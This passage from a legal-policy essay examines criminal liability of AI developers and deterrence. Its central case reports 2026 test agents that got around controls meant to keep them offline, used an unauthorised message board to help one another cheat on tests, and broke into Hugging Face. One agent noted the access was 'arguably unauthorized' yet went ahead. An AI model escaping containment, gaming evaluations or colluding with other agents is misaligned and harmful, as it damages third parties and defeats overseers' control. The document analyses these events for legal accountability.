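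German law would treat missing safeguards differently. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026), a study that two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors helped carry out, examines the use of image models to make child sexual abuse material. It treats the user as the main offender and the person responsible for the model as a possible accomplice, who assists by providing it. Missing or outdated moderation may show that the provider consciously accepted the risk. Terms of use that forbid such images do not protect the provider, and may even help prove that the provider foresaw them. A charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed if the provider used state-of-the-art safeguards.

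The German approach is harder on a careless provider than the Yuyao court's reasoning, but it applies only if the user committed a crime. It would also shift responsibility away from the company that built the original model, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues place responsibility mainly on whoever modified the model last. Krook suggests that when a user defeats reasonable safeguards, prosecutors could check the company's internal tests for evidence that the developers knew about that particular misuse.

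### Where the offence does not exist

In many countries, Wang and Li could legally have sold the same conversations to adults. Adults in Germany can legally buy pornography, although Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a provider who lets minors use a model could commit a separate offence. England and the United States still have obscenity laws, but prosecutors there rarely use them against written fiction about adults.

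Prosecutors also have to prove less under Article 363 than for most of the offences that a chatbot's developer might face elsewhere. The article does not require that anyone was injured. If a chatbot encouraged a man to kill himself and a prosecutor charged its developer with homicide, the prosecutor would still have to prove causation and state of mind after proving that the developer was the author of the words.

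The courts' reasoning on authorship applies more easily to other crimes of making something forbidden. In England, for example, the Computer Misuse Act prohibits making a program with the intent that somebody use it for hacking. If a developer removes a coding model's restrictions and sells access to criminals who want ransomware, a prosecutor could argue that the developer made each program the model wrote for them, even if the police arrested the customers before they used it.

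## AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hacking laws are much harder to apply when an AI system breaks into a computer and nobody wanted it to. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

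OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, copies of the models that each worked on a task independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the records, and its agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether its safeguards had been adequate, which would be particularly relevant in a criminal case.

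Other companies then found similar incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its tests and disclosed three intrusions, and later a fourth. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that some test environments had been left open "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

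### What the hacking laws require

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning about the attack, which would be close to a confession if a human hacker had written it. Since a court cannot convict the agent, a prosecutor has to find a person who meets the definition of an offence.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. When Congress passed the Act in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" in an earlier law with "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective". In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who makes a computer do something "with intent to secure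 access" to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(2) | Intends to access a computer without authorisation | Nowhere |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program or command, and intends damage | Nowhere |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intends to access a computer without authorisation | Causing damage |
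| UK, section 1 | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| UK, section 3 | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Impairing a computer, a program or data |
| UK, section 3ZA | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Causing serious damage |

Recklessness therefore matters only if the defendant has first done something deliberately wrong. An American hacker who deliberately enters a hospital's computers and recklessly crashes them may be guilty of the reckless damage offence, but someone who never meant to enter them is not. Another American offence, section 1030(a)(5)(C), also requires intentional access, though it requires no particular state of mind about the damage. Sections 3 and 3ZA of the British Act are slightly wider because they do not require an intention to gain access, but the defendant must still know, not just suspect, that the act is unauthorised.

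An American court has convicted a developer whose program got out of his control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but he underestimated how often it would copy itself, and it crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. He was convicted and sentenced to three years' probation. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

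Morris had built his worm to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them. His case would therefore not help much against the people who prepared OpenAI's test, but it would be a good precedent against someone who sends hacking agents onto the internet and then loses control of them.

A prosecutor might try a general federal law under which anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself. This law works like the old rule about innocent agents, and both fail here because nobody at OpenAI set out to cause the break-in. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, so the agents' messages to one another don't count. Aiding and abetting requires that somebody else committed a crime.

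California, where OpenAI is based, has a statute that is more promising for prosecutors. Section 502 of its Penal Code covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. The phrase "causes to be accessed" fits a developer better than the wording of the federal Act, and knowledge is easier to prove than a conscious objective. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer knew the agents would break into somebody's computer, not just that they might.

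### The engineer who configured the test

Suppose that one engineer configured the July test. (OpenAI's account does not identify the people who did.) She chose the tasks and told the agents to break into practice software. She left off some of the safeguards that the public version of ChatGPT has, because the test was meant to show what the models could do without them. She believed that the agents could not reach the internet.

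She committed no offence under either Act. She intended the agents to attack only the practice software, which she was allowed to attack, so she lacked the intent required by section 1 of the British Act, even though that intent need not be directed at any particular computer. Section 3 does not cover her either, because she did not know that she was causing anything unauthorised. An engineer at Anthropic who left a test connected to the internet by mistake would have the same defence, even if the mistake was very careless, because neither Act punishes carelessness about access.

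In October she runs the same test again on the same model, with no new precautions. Before July she might honestly have thought an escape was science fiction. But she has since read OpenAI's report and the news about Anthropic, Meta and Google, so she knows that agents in her kind of test have broken into other companies. Prosecutors usually find this awareness the hardest part of recklessness to prove. Even if she denied reading any of it, a jury would be unlikely to believe that a specialist in these tests had missed the news.

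The warnings also change how large the risk looks. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and she runs 30,000 of them, the chance that at least one escapes is 95 per cent, assuming the agents act independently. But in July the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could lead hundreds of others to join an attack.

Her justification is weaker too. OpenAI found afterwards that its existing monitoring, which did not run on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls in the public ChatGPT could make the model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. Before these findings, she could say that she did not know how much the precautions would help. She can still say that a company needs to learn what a model can do before choosing safeguards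 for it, which is a good reason to run the test but does not explain why she ran it without monitoring.

The October engineer is therefore probably reckless, but still not guilty under the federal Act, because recklessness about access is not enough. She would be at greater risk of conviction in California if the prosecutor could show that she regarded an escape as practically certain. English courts also allow a jury to find that a person intended a result if she knew it was virtually certain. Each new incident she reads about brings her awareness of a risk closer to that kind of knowledge. But believing that an escape was 95 per cent likely may not be enough, and the prosecutor would have to prove that she thought in terms of probabilities at all.

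Most engineers would change the test before repeating it. If an engineer isolates the agents better, turns on the monitoring and has somebody watch the alerts, and the agents still escape by a method no one had thought of, a prosecutor would struggle to prove even recklessness. The method's novelty alone would not excuse her, but her precautions would make it very difficult to call her conduct a gross deviation.

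### What OpenAI's staff knew in May

According to OpenAI, its staff saw problems with the agents weeks before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. It made some repairs and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

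According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was. If that is true, some employees had the warning and others decided to continue, and a prosecutor would have faced the same difficulty at Uber. The employee at greatest risk of prosecution would be somebody who saw the activity in May and then approved the restart. OpenAI's account does not show that anyone did both. METR and Redwood did not check that account, and most of the records they studied begin on 7 July, so a prosecutor would want the messages from May and June.

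Recklessness would matter much more if a break-in killed someone. Suppose agents from the October test enter a hospital's network, its records become unavailable and a patient dies. Manslaughter does not require intent to hack. The Model Penal Code also makes it a crime to recklessly put others in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. But the engineer would have to be aware of a danger to life, and the published incidents mainly showed her that agents might steal data. Such a charge would be considerably easier to prove if she had also been warned that agents had reached medical systems.

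### Who is investigating

No prosecutor seems to have announced a criminal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the officials involved are state attorneys general using consumer-protection law. In August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A multistate letter that month demanded that the company stop the tests until it showed it could run them responsibly.

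Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on 24 August. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names the company's chief executive in its headline, but the inquiry is into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and similar laws. These laws fit the facts awkwardly because they protect customers from dishonest or unfair sellers, while Hugging Face's complaint would be that somebody broke into its servers.

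California opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served an investigative subpoena. That department brings both criminal and civil cases, so its inquiry could in principle become criminal.

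The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It cannot prosecute anyone, but it can refer evidence of a crime to the Justice Department. An executive who has to testify is not necessarily a suspect.

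The civil inquiries could still lead to individual convictions if someone lies in them. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that arguably none of the new state AI laws required OpenAI to report the intrusion. If so, nobody had to sign a report that might be false, but anyone who answers a subpoena risks making a false statement. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by hiding a data breach from it. He received probation. An engineer who deleted the messages from May could face much greater criminal liability than the one who configured the test.

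### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida does have a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but it began with an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured several others. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation on 21 April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting (Fortune, 2026).

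In this case, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, a human is accused of the crime. Florida treats a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have had a conscious intent that the crime be done, and an OpenAI engineer who had never heard of Ikner could not have had that intent.

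Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes Uthmeier as considering charges against the corporation. But his subpoena asks for a chart of OpenAI's managers and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. A prosecutor looking for individuals to charge would want the same chart and list. The subpoena also asks for OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police. If an employee had read Ikner's messages before the shooting and ignored them, they would have known of the danger, but the prosecutor would still need to show that they had a legal duty to report it and intended to help him.

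In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the inquiry as looking at possible charges. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees by early December. Uthmeier also wants new penalties for chatbot companies (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which he would need less if he were confident that the present law was enough.

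Florida's separate civil lawsuit names Altman as a defendant. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and cited the Hugging Face breach among his reasons. Altman could not go to prison for losing the suit. But if the judge granted the injunction, a manager who knowingly defied it could be jailed for contempt of court, even without proof that a model had harmed anyone.

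### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, wants to extend the American rule on companies' liability for their employees' crimes to cover their AI systems. As Slabe summarises the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own. The law would then treat OpenAI as having entered Hugging Face's computers itself. A court would infer the company's state of mind from patterns in the harm its systems caused.

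OpenAI and a prosecutor would dispute both conditions, control and benefit. OpenAI would say that it had lost control of the agents and gained nothing from their attack, which did not improve their scores. A prosecutor would answer that companies are liable for employees who disobey instructions, and that OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes and could have switched it off. The prosecutor's answer is better, because otherwise a company could escape liability by controlling its systems badly.

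Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former policy adviser in Australia, has other objections. Under Diamantis's rule, a company with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none if their agents do the same thing. A judge could fine the careful company less, but it would still have a conviction. Slabe also thinks that a pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. It would be easier to prove in the Hugging Face case than in most, because hundreds of agents took part and left records of their reasoning. A prosecutor would still have to fit a machine's behaviour into offences that legislators wrote for people.

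The proposal would not make the engineer guilty merely because the company was. It might affect her indirectly, because accomplice liability requires a principal and the company could be one. If the agents' break-in counted as OpenAI's crime, an employee who saw it happening and deliberately helped it along could be an accomplice. The engineer who configured the July test would still not be liable, since she neither knew of the break-in nor wanted it.

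### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new offence for companies. The prosecution would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a certain threshold. Deployment would include internal use, so tests like OpenAI's would count. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British law on large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. He also cites *Park*, which let an officer plead that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

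At a trial over the July intrusion, the prosecutor would point to the warning signs in May and to the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere but not on these tests. The company would answer that it had checked the isolation beforehand and that the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Neither side would have to discuss whether a machine can intend anything. But if the legislature set the threshold for harm at a death or tens of millions of dollars in losses, Hugging Face's case might not qualify.

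Some lawyers would rather leave the matter to civil courts. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, which found that English private law can generally deal with harm from AI without wholesale reform. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further and would make AI developers pay for damage even if they had been careful. Slabe has some sympathy with that as a way to compensate victims, but he notes that Hugging Face did not sue and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. A smaller company that relies on the rest of the industry might well prefer that to suing, but a criminal prosecution does not depend on the victim's commercial interests.

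The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Slabe calls his proposal a negligence offence with the burden reversed. Jurors who thought the precautions were as likely to be reasonable as not would have to convict. He justifies this by saying that the company has the evidence, which is certainly true of the records of an internal test. The argument would be much harder to accept for an engineer who had left the company and could no longer see its files.

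As Slabe describes it, the offence applies only to the company. Britain's Bribery Act is similar. Senior officers can be liable if they consent to their company's bribery, but not for the company's separate offence of failing to prevent bribery. The engineer would probably be a witness, and her requests for monitoring and the replies she received would be some of the best evidence of whether the precautions were reasonable.

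A legislature could add a clause covering senior managers. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. A similar clause for AI could cover a head of research who had read the May warnings and refused to pay for monitoring, but it should not cover the engineer who had asked for the monitoring.

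## How personal liability would change what developers do

A head of research who could go to prison for refusing to fund monitoring might fund it, or she might tell her staff to stop requesting it in writing. Economists have worked out when to expect each response. Researchers have also studied builders, bankers, pilots and nurses, who already face personal liability, but have hardly studied programmers.

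### Weighing a bonus against a prison term

In 1968 the American economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice like any other. On this view, the law deters a person if

*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *f* is what the punishment would cost that person, and *g* is what he or she would gain from the offence.

In the delivery-van example, suppose that waiting two months for the fix would cost the company $30 million and the engineer a $40,000 bonus, and that an early release has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a death and a conviction. If the company faces a fine of $500 million, its expected punishment is only $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it releases the van. The fine would have to exceed $3 billion to change that. If the engineer faces a prison term that she thinks is as bad as losing $5 million, her expected punishment is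 $50,000, which is more than the bonus, so she refuses to sign off on the release.

Prison can deter people who have too little money for a large fine to matter, according to Open Casebook. Companies cannot go to prison, and fines may do little to deter them in practice, since even record fines seldom affect a company's share price, according to Coffee (2022) in *Crime and the Corporation*.

But small changes could reverse the engineer's refusal. If prosecutors win only half as many of these cases, her expected punishment falls to $25,000 and she signs. The company could also double her bonus, since it has millions to gain, although the payment might look bad to a jury. The calculation also assumes that she has thought about the risk from rain. If she hasn't, she can't weigh it against a bonus, though a general fear of prosecution might make her consider it.

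Punishing only the company can fail to deter careless employees, even if the company disciplines its own staff. As Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explain in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, a company can sack a careless employee or withhold her pay, but that is often trivial next to the harm she can cause. The captain of a supertanker, for example, can do hundreds of millions of dollars of damage but may own almost nothing.

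In one example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 per cent if an employee is careless and 1 per cent if she is careful, and being careful costs her $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But if the company can only withhold her wage of about $32,000 after an accident, care saves her 3 per cent of that, or about $970, so she stays careless even though the company must pay for all the harm. If the state can also fine her $100,000, she stands to lose about $133,000 in an accident. Care then saves her $4,000 on average, so she is careful.

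The company saves money too, although it has to pay her more for accepting the risk of a fine. Its yearly cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would deduct the employee's fine from what the company owes, so that the two together pay for the harm exactly once.

The example also shows why carelessness is harder to deter in a team. The employee benefits from taking care only if they expect to lose more than about $67,000 after an accident. If the authorities can tell which member of a team was careless only half the time, the penalty has to double to have the same effect. With forty engineers and a neural network that nobody can explain, the chance of identifying the right person may be far lower than half.

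Polinsky and Shavell would add the threat of prison where people are too poor for fines to deter them. They would make the company pay for the harm even if nobody was careless, but punish employees only for negligence. If the standard of care is clear, employees meet it, and the state rarely has to imprison anyone. The argument is weaker if courts make mistakes, because a careful employee who fears conviction may take excessive precautions or give up useful work. This problem is serious for AI, where specialists still disagree about what careful testing involves.

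### Why a company may prefer not to look

Punishing the company can also backfire. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that a company that looks for wrongdoing by its staff prevents some of it but also uncovers evidence against itself.

Suppose a company's AI agents break into outside systems ten times a year, the authorities discover one break-in in ten, and each discovery costs the company $10 million. The company expects to pay $10 million a year. Monitoring would prevent four of the break-ins but leave a clear record of the other six, so the company would then expect to pay $60 million. This gives it a strong financial reason not to monitor its agents.

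Arlen later told an interviewer that strict company liability had discouraged firms from doing "the thing that we most needed", namely detecting crimes, reporting them and cooperating (Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*). In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) proposed making a company criminally liable if it failed to do those things and imposing only civil penalties if it did them all. In the example, monitoring would save money if each reported break-in cost less than about $1.7 million, leaving out the cost of the monitoring itself.

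Hamdani and Klement argue that larger penalties can be counterproductive, because the threat of destroying a professional firm, as a prosecution destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, may discourage people in the firm from monitoring one another.

American prosecutors now reward companies that report themselves and hand over evidence against the individuals responsible, according to Arlen (2022). This encourages companies to investigate, but also to blame someone junior. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, criticised such arrangements for encouraging prosecutors to pursue subordinates instead of large companies. An engineer whose employer is negotiating with prosecutors should therefore get her own lawyer.

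### Building sites, banks and company accounts

In Australia, managers can go to prison over deaths at work. By July 2024, every state and territory except New South Wales and Tasmania had an industrial manslaughter offence, which can apply to a business or one of its officers, according to HFW's *Industrial manslaughter offence in Australia*. Those two states soon introduced the offence too.

So far companies have borne most of the punishment. NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws* reports four convictions since 2012 for the state's most serious existing safety offence, all of companies. The first company convicted of workplace manslaughter in Victoria, a stonemasonry firm, was fined A$1.3 million, according to WorkSafe Tasmania. A forklift had tipped over and crushed a young subcontractor. The firm's director avoided prison because he had pleaded guilty early, shown remorse and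 had a good record, according to Austin's *Stiff penalties for workplace deaths are doing their job*.

Austin's title claims more than the figures support. Australia's workplace death rate had been falling for years before Victoria's law took effect in 2020, so a further fall does not show that the law caused it.

An earlier reform provides better evidence. In 2012 and 2013 all but two states adopted standard safety laws, which gave company officers a personal duty of due diligence, and inspectors became more active. Bilgrami and colleagues, in *Do standardised workplace health and safety laws and increased enforcement activities*, compared workers in the states that changed their laws with workers in the states that did not, before and after the reform. This difference-in-differences design can show cause if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The reform reduced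 workers' chances of receiving injury compensation. National injury figures suggest that this was mainly because fewer people got hurt, though some employers may have discouraged claims. The study cannot separate the effect of the officers' duty from that of the extra inspections, and it does not cover manslaughter laws.

British banks name the people responsible in advance. Since March 2016, each senior manager has had a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". A manager who breaks the rules can be fined or banned from the industry.

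In the regulator's own survey, reported in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms that responded thought the rules had improved behaviour. The Prudential Regulation Authority admitted that firms might answer favourably when a regulator asks about its own rules. It also cited an independent survey of bank staff, in which the share who believed their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. That is more convincing, but there was no comparison group of banks without the rules.

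A trade association surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found more caution at the top but less evidence of change further down, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Some of the senior industry people interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) described clearer records of decisions, while others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risks to protect themselves.

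Bankers probably changed their behaviour for some reason other than a high chance of punishment. By September 2020, Britain's other financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine under the rules, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). A separate offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody seems to have been tried for it. Around the time it came into force in 2016, a lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* expected people to see it largely as a political move. The British evidence is therefore about named responsibility and has little bearing on the threat of prison.

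The UK government is now cutting the rules back, mostly below the top level. Its paper *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announces plans to halve the burden and to remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from statute. Banks had complained that they carried out thousands of assessments that added little. Developers could expect similar paperwork if every programmer at an AI company needed a certificate of fitness.

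American executives face a more direct threat under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully can bring twenty. But the first chief executive tried under this rule, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the fraud.

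In 2008 the accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared company accounts from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. After the Act, managers manipulated the bookkeeping less but more often changed the business itself to reach profit targets, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward. The comparison cannot show that making executives certify their accounts caused this, because the Act changed much else and the accounting scandals before it had frightened managers. But it suggests a risk for AI companies. An executive who has to certify a model's safety score might have the model trained to pass the test instead of falsifying the score.

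### What happens to reporting after a prosecution

Personal liability may prevent some accidents but make later ones harder to prevent if people stop reporting mistakes. In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon in Flight International, Dutch controllers then reported half as many incidents.

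According to Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the Danish aviation authority, a freedom of information law required the authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports in 1997. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, without any prosecution. Fear of press coverage may therefore discourage reporting as much as fear of prison does.

A 2001 Danish law requires pilots, controllers and others to report near misses, but forbids officials to disclose the reports or use them to prosecute the people who filed them. Flight reports rose by more than 75 per cent in two years, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because the same law made failing to report an offence, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from immunity. An indirect check comes from a voluntary programme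 for air traffic controllers in the United States, which also produced far more reports than before (Rosenkrans, *Voluntary Revelations*, 2012).

For *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009), who moved to air traffic control after some 20 years in the aviation police, interviewed 57 people, mostly from Dutch aviation and the courts. He found that many pilots and controllers talk openly to the police after an accident because they do not realise they may be incriminating themselves. One pilot was appalled to learn that an honest account of a collision could lead to her arrest. If software engineers are equally unaware of their legal risk, the first well-publicised prosecution of one could change their behaviour far more than the statute it was based on did.

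The best-known recent case comes from medicine. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, overrode the safeguards on an electronic medicine cabinet, took out a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. She reported the mistake promptly. The hospital fired her, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of neglecting an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

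Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital that summer. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken orders, even if waiting for written ones delayed treatment. These are expectations from a very small group, and the researchers did not count reports before and after the verdict. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses already feared being blamed for faulty systems before the jury convicted Vaught.

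Japanese figures seem to show that prosecuting doctors does not discourage reporting. *Doctor as criminal* finds that prosecutions over patient deaths rose between 1998 and 2008, and that doctors reported more deaths to the police. But Japanese doctors could be punished for not reporting suspicious deaths, and more reports naturally led to more prosecutions. A death that a family already knows about is also much harder to hide than a near miss.

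*Criminal prosecution and physician supply* (Morita, 2018) estimates the causal effect of prosecuting a Japanese obstetrician after a patient died in Fukushima prefecture in 2004. Comparing the prefecture with others, it estimates that the prosecution reduced the number of obstetricians there by 13 per cent. Some moved into gynaecology, which carries less risk. The doctor's acquittal did not reverse the loss. The study covers only one prosecution in one prefecture, and it measures where doctors work, not how safely they work. But it suggests that a weak case against a developer could do lasting damage to the field even if it ends in acquittal.

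### Evidence on programmers

Nobody seems to have measured how programmers changed their work after the arrests of Tornado Cash's founders. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) studied the software's users on three blockchains and found that use fell sharply after the American sanctions of August 2022 and recovered only partly after the Treasury lifted them. But the Dutch police arrested Pertsev, one of the founders, within days of the sanctions, so the effects of the sanctions and the arrest cannot be separated in these figures.

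Counting contributions to the code would also be difficult. After the sanctions, the code-sharing website GitHub removed the project's main repository and its principal developers' accounts, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Their recorded activity would have fallen even if none of them had been frightened. The computer scientist Matthew Green republished the code with EFF's legal support. EFF reported that a court later made clear that the sanctions did not prohibit programmers from working on it, but that ruling did not protect them from prosecution. A good study would compare work on privacy software with work on other cryptocurrency projects before and after the arrests, and would exclude the deleted accounts.

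*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of developers' attitudes, finds that AI developers left the main responsibility with users, regardless of how responsible they themselves were. But the possibility of physical harm made them feel personally responsible, and regulation made them consider ethical questions. The threat of prison might therefore seem fairer to someone who builds cars than to someone who builds a chatbot. However, the study predates today's AI agents, and attitudes are a poor guide to what people do under threat.

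Public statements are even less reliable, since the start-up founders who said that SB 1047 could put developers in jail were trying to defeat the bill. Krook notes that developers have also publicly acknowledged how grave the harms from AI could be, which makes it harder for them to say that they could not have predicted those harms. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an engineer to stop giving interviews, even though a general warning about catastrophe is weak evidence that someone foresaw a particular accident.

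### Who can refuse, and who takes the blame

The threat of prison can help an engineer who wants to stop an unsafe release. Without it, she is asking her company to give up, say, $30 million because of her opinion. If signing off on the release might be a crime, her manager can no longer dismiss her refusal as temperament and may start to worry too.

This works only if the company cannot ask somebody else to sign. If a colleague who has not seen the rain report signs instead, the van goes out on time and the best-informed person has no influence on the decision. A rule could require the company to attach any refusal, with the reasons, to the form that the next person signs, so that person would know what she knew. British banks have made a modest change in this direction, and some told the Prudential Regulation Authority that its rules had led to better handovers between senior staff.

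Bankers wrote more when they became personally responsible, while Dutch controllers wrote less. These findings are consistent, because a banker's record usually shows that he took reasonable steps and a controller's report shows that he made a mistake. An AI company would probably see both effects. A tester would have good reason to warn her manager in writing, since the warning protects her, and the manager would have good reason to reply by telephone. A jury might then have to decide what two people said in an unrecorded call, as in Forkner's case.

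Personal liability may drive away fewer executives than feared. Hickman and Brener found little effect on recruitment, although Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* had reported that some bankers were playing down their importance to avoid the new posts. The Fukushima obstetricians reacted more strongly, perhaps because they had seen prosecutors charge a colleague, while few bankers had seen a regulator punish anyone. Programmers can change employer, product or country more easily than doctors can change speciality. If the most careful programmers leave first, the threat of liability could make the remaining work more dangerous.

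The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little real control over an automated system but takes the blame for it. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it, as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which people blamed the plant's operators, although a light on the control panel had misled them about a valve. Vasquez, alone in Uber's test car, fits the description well.

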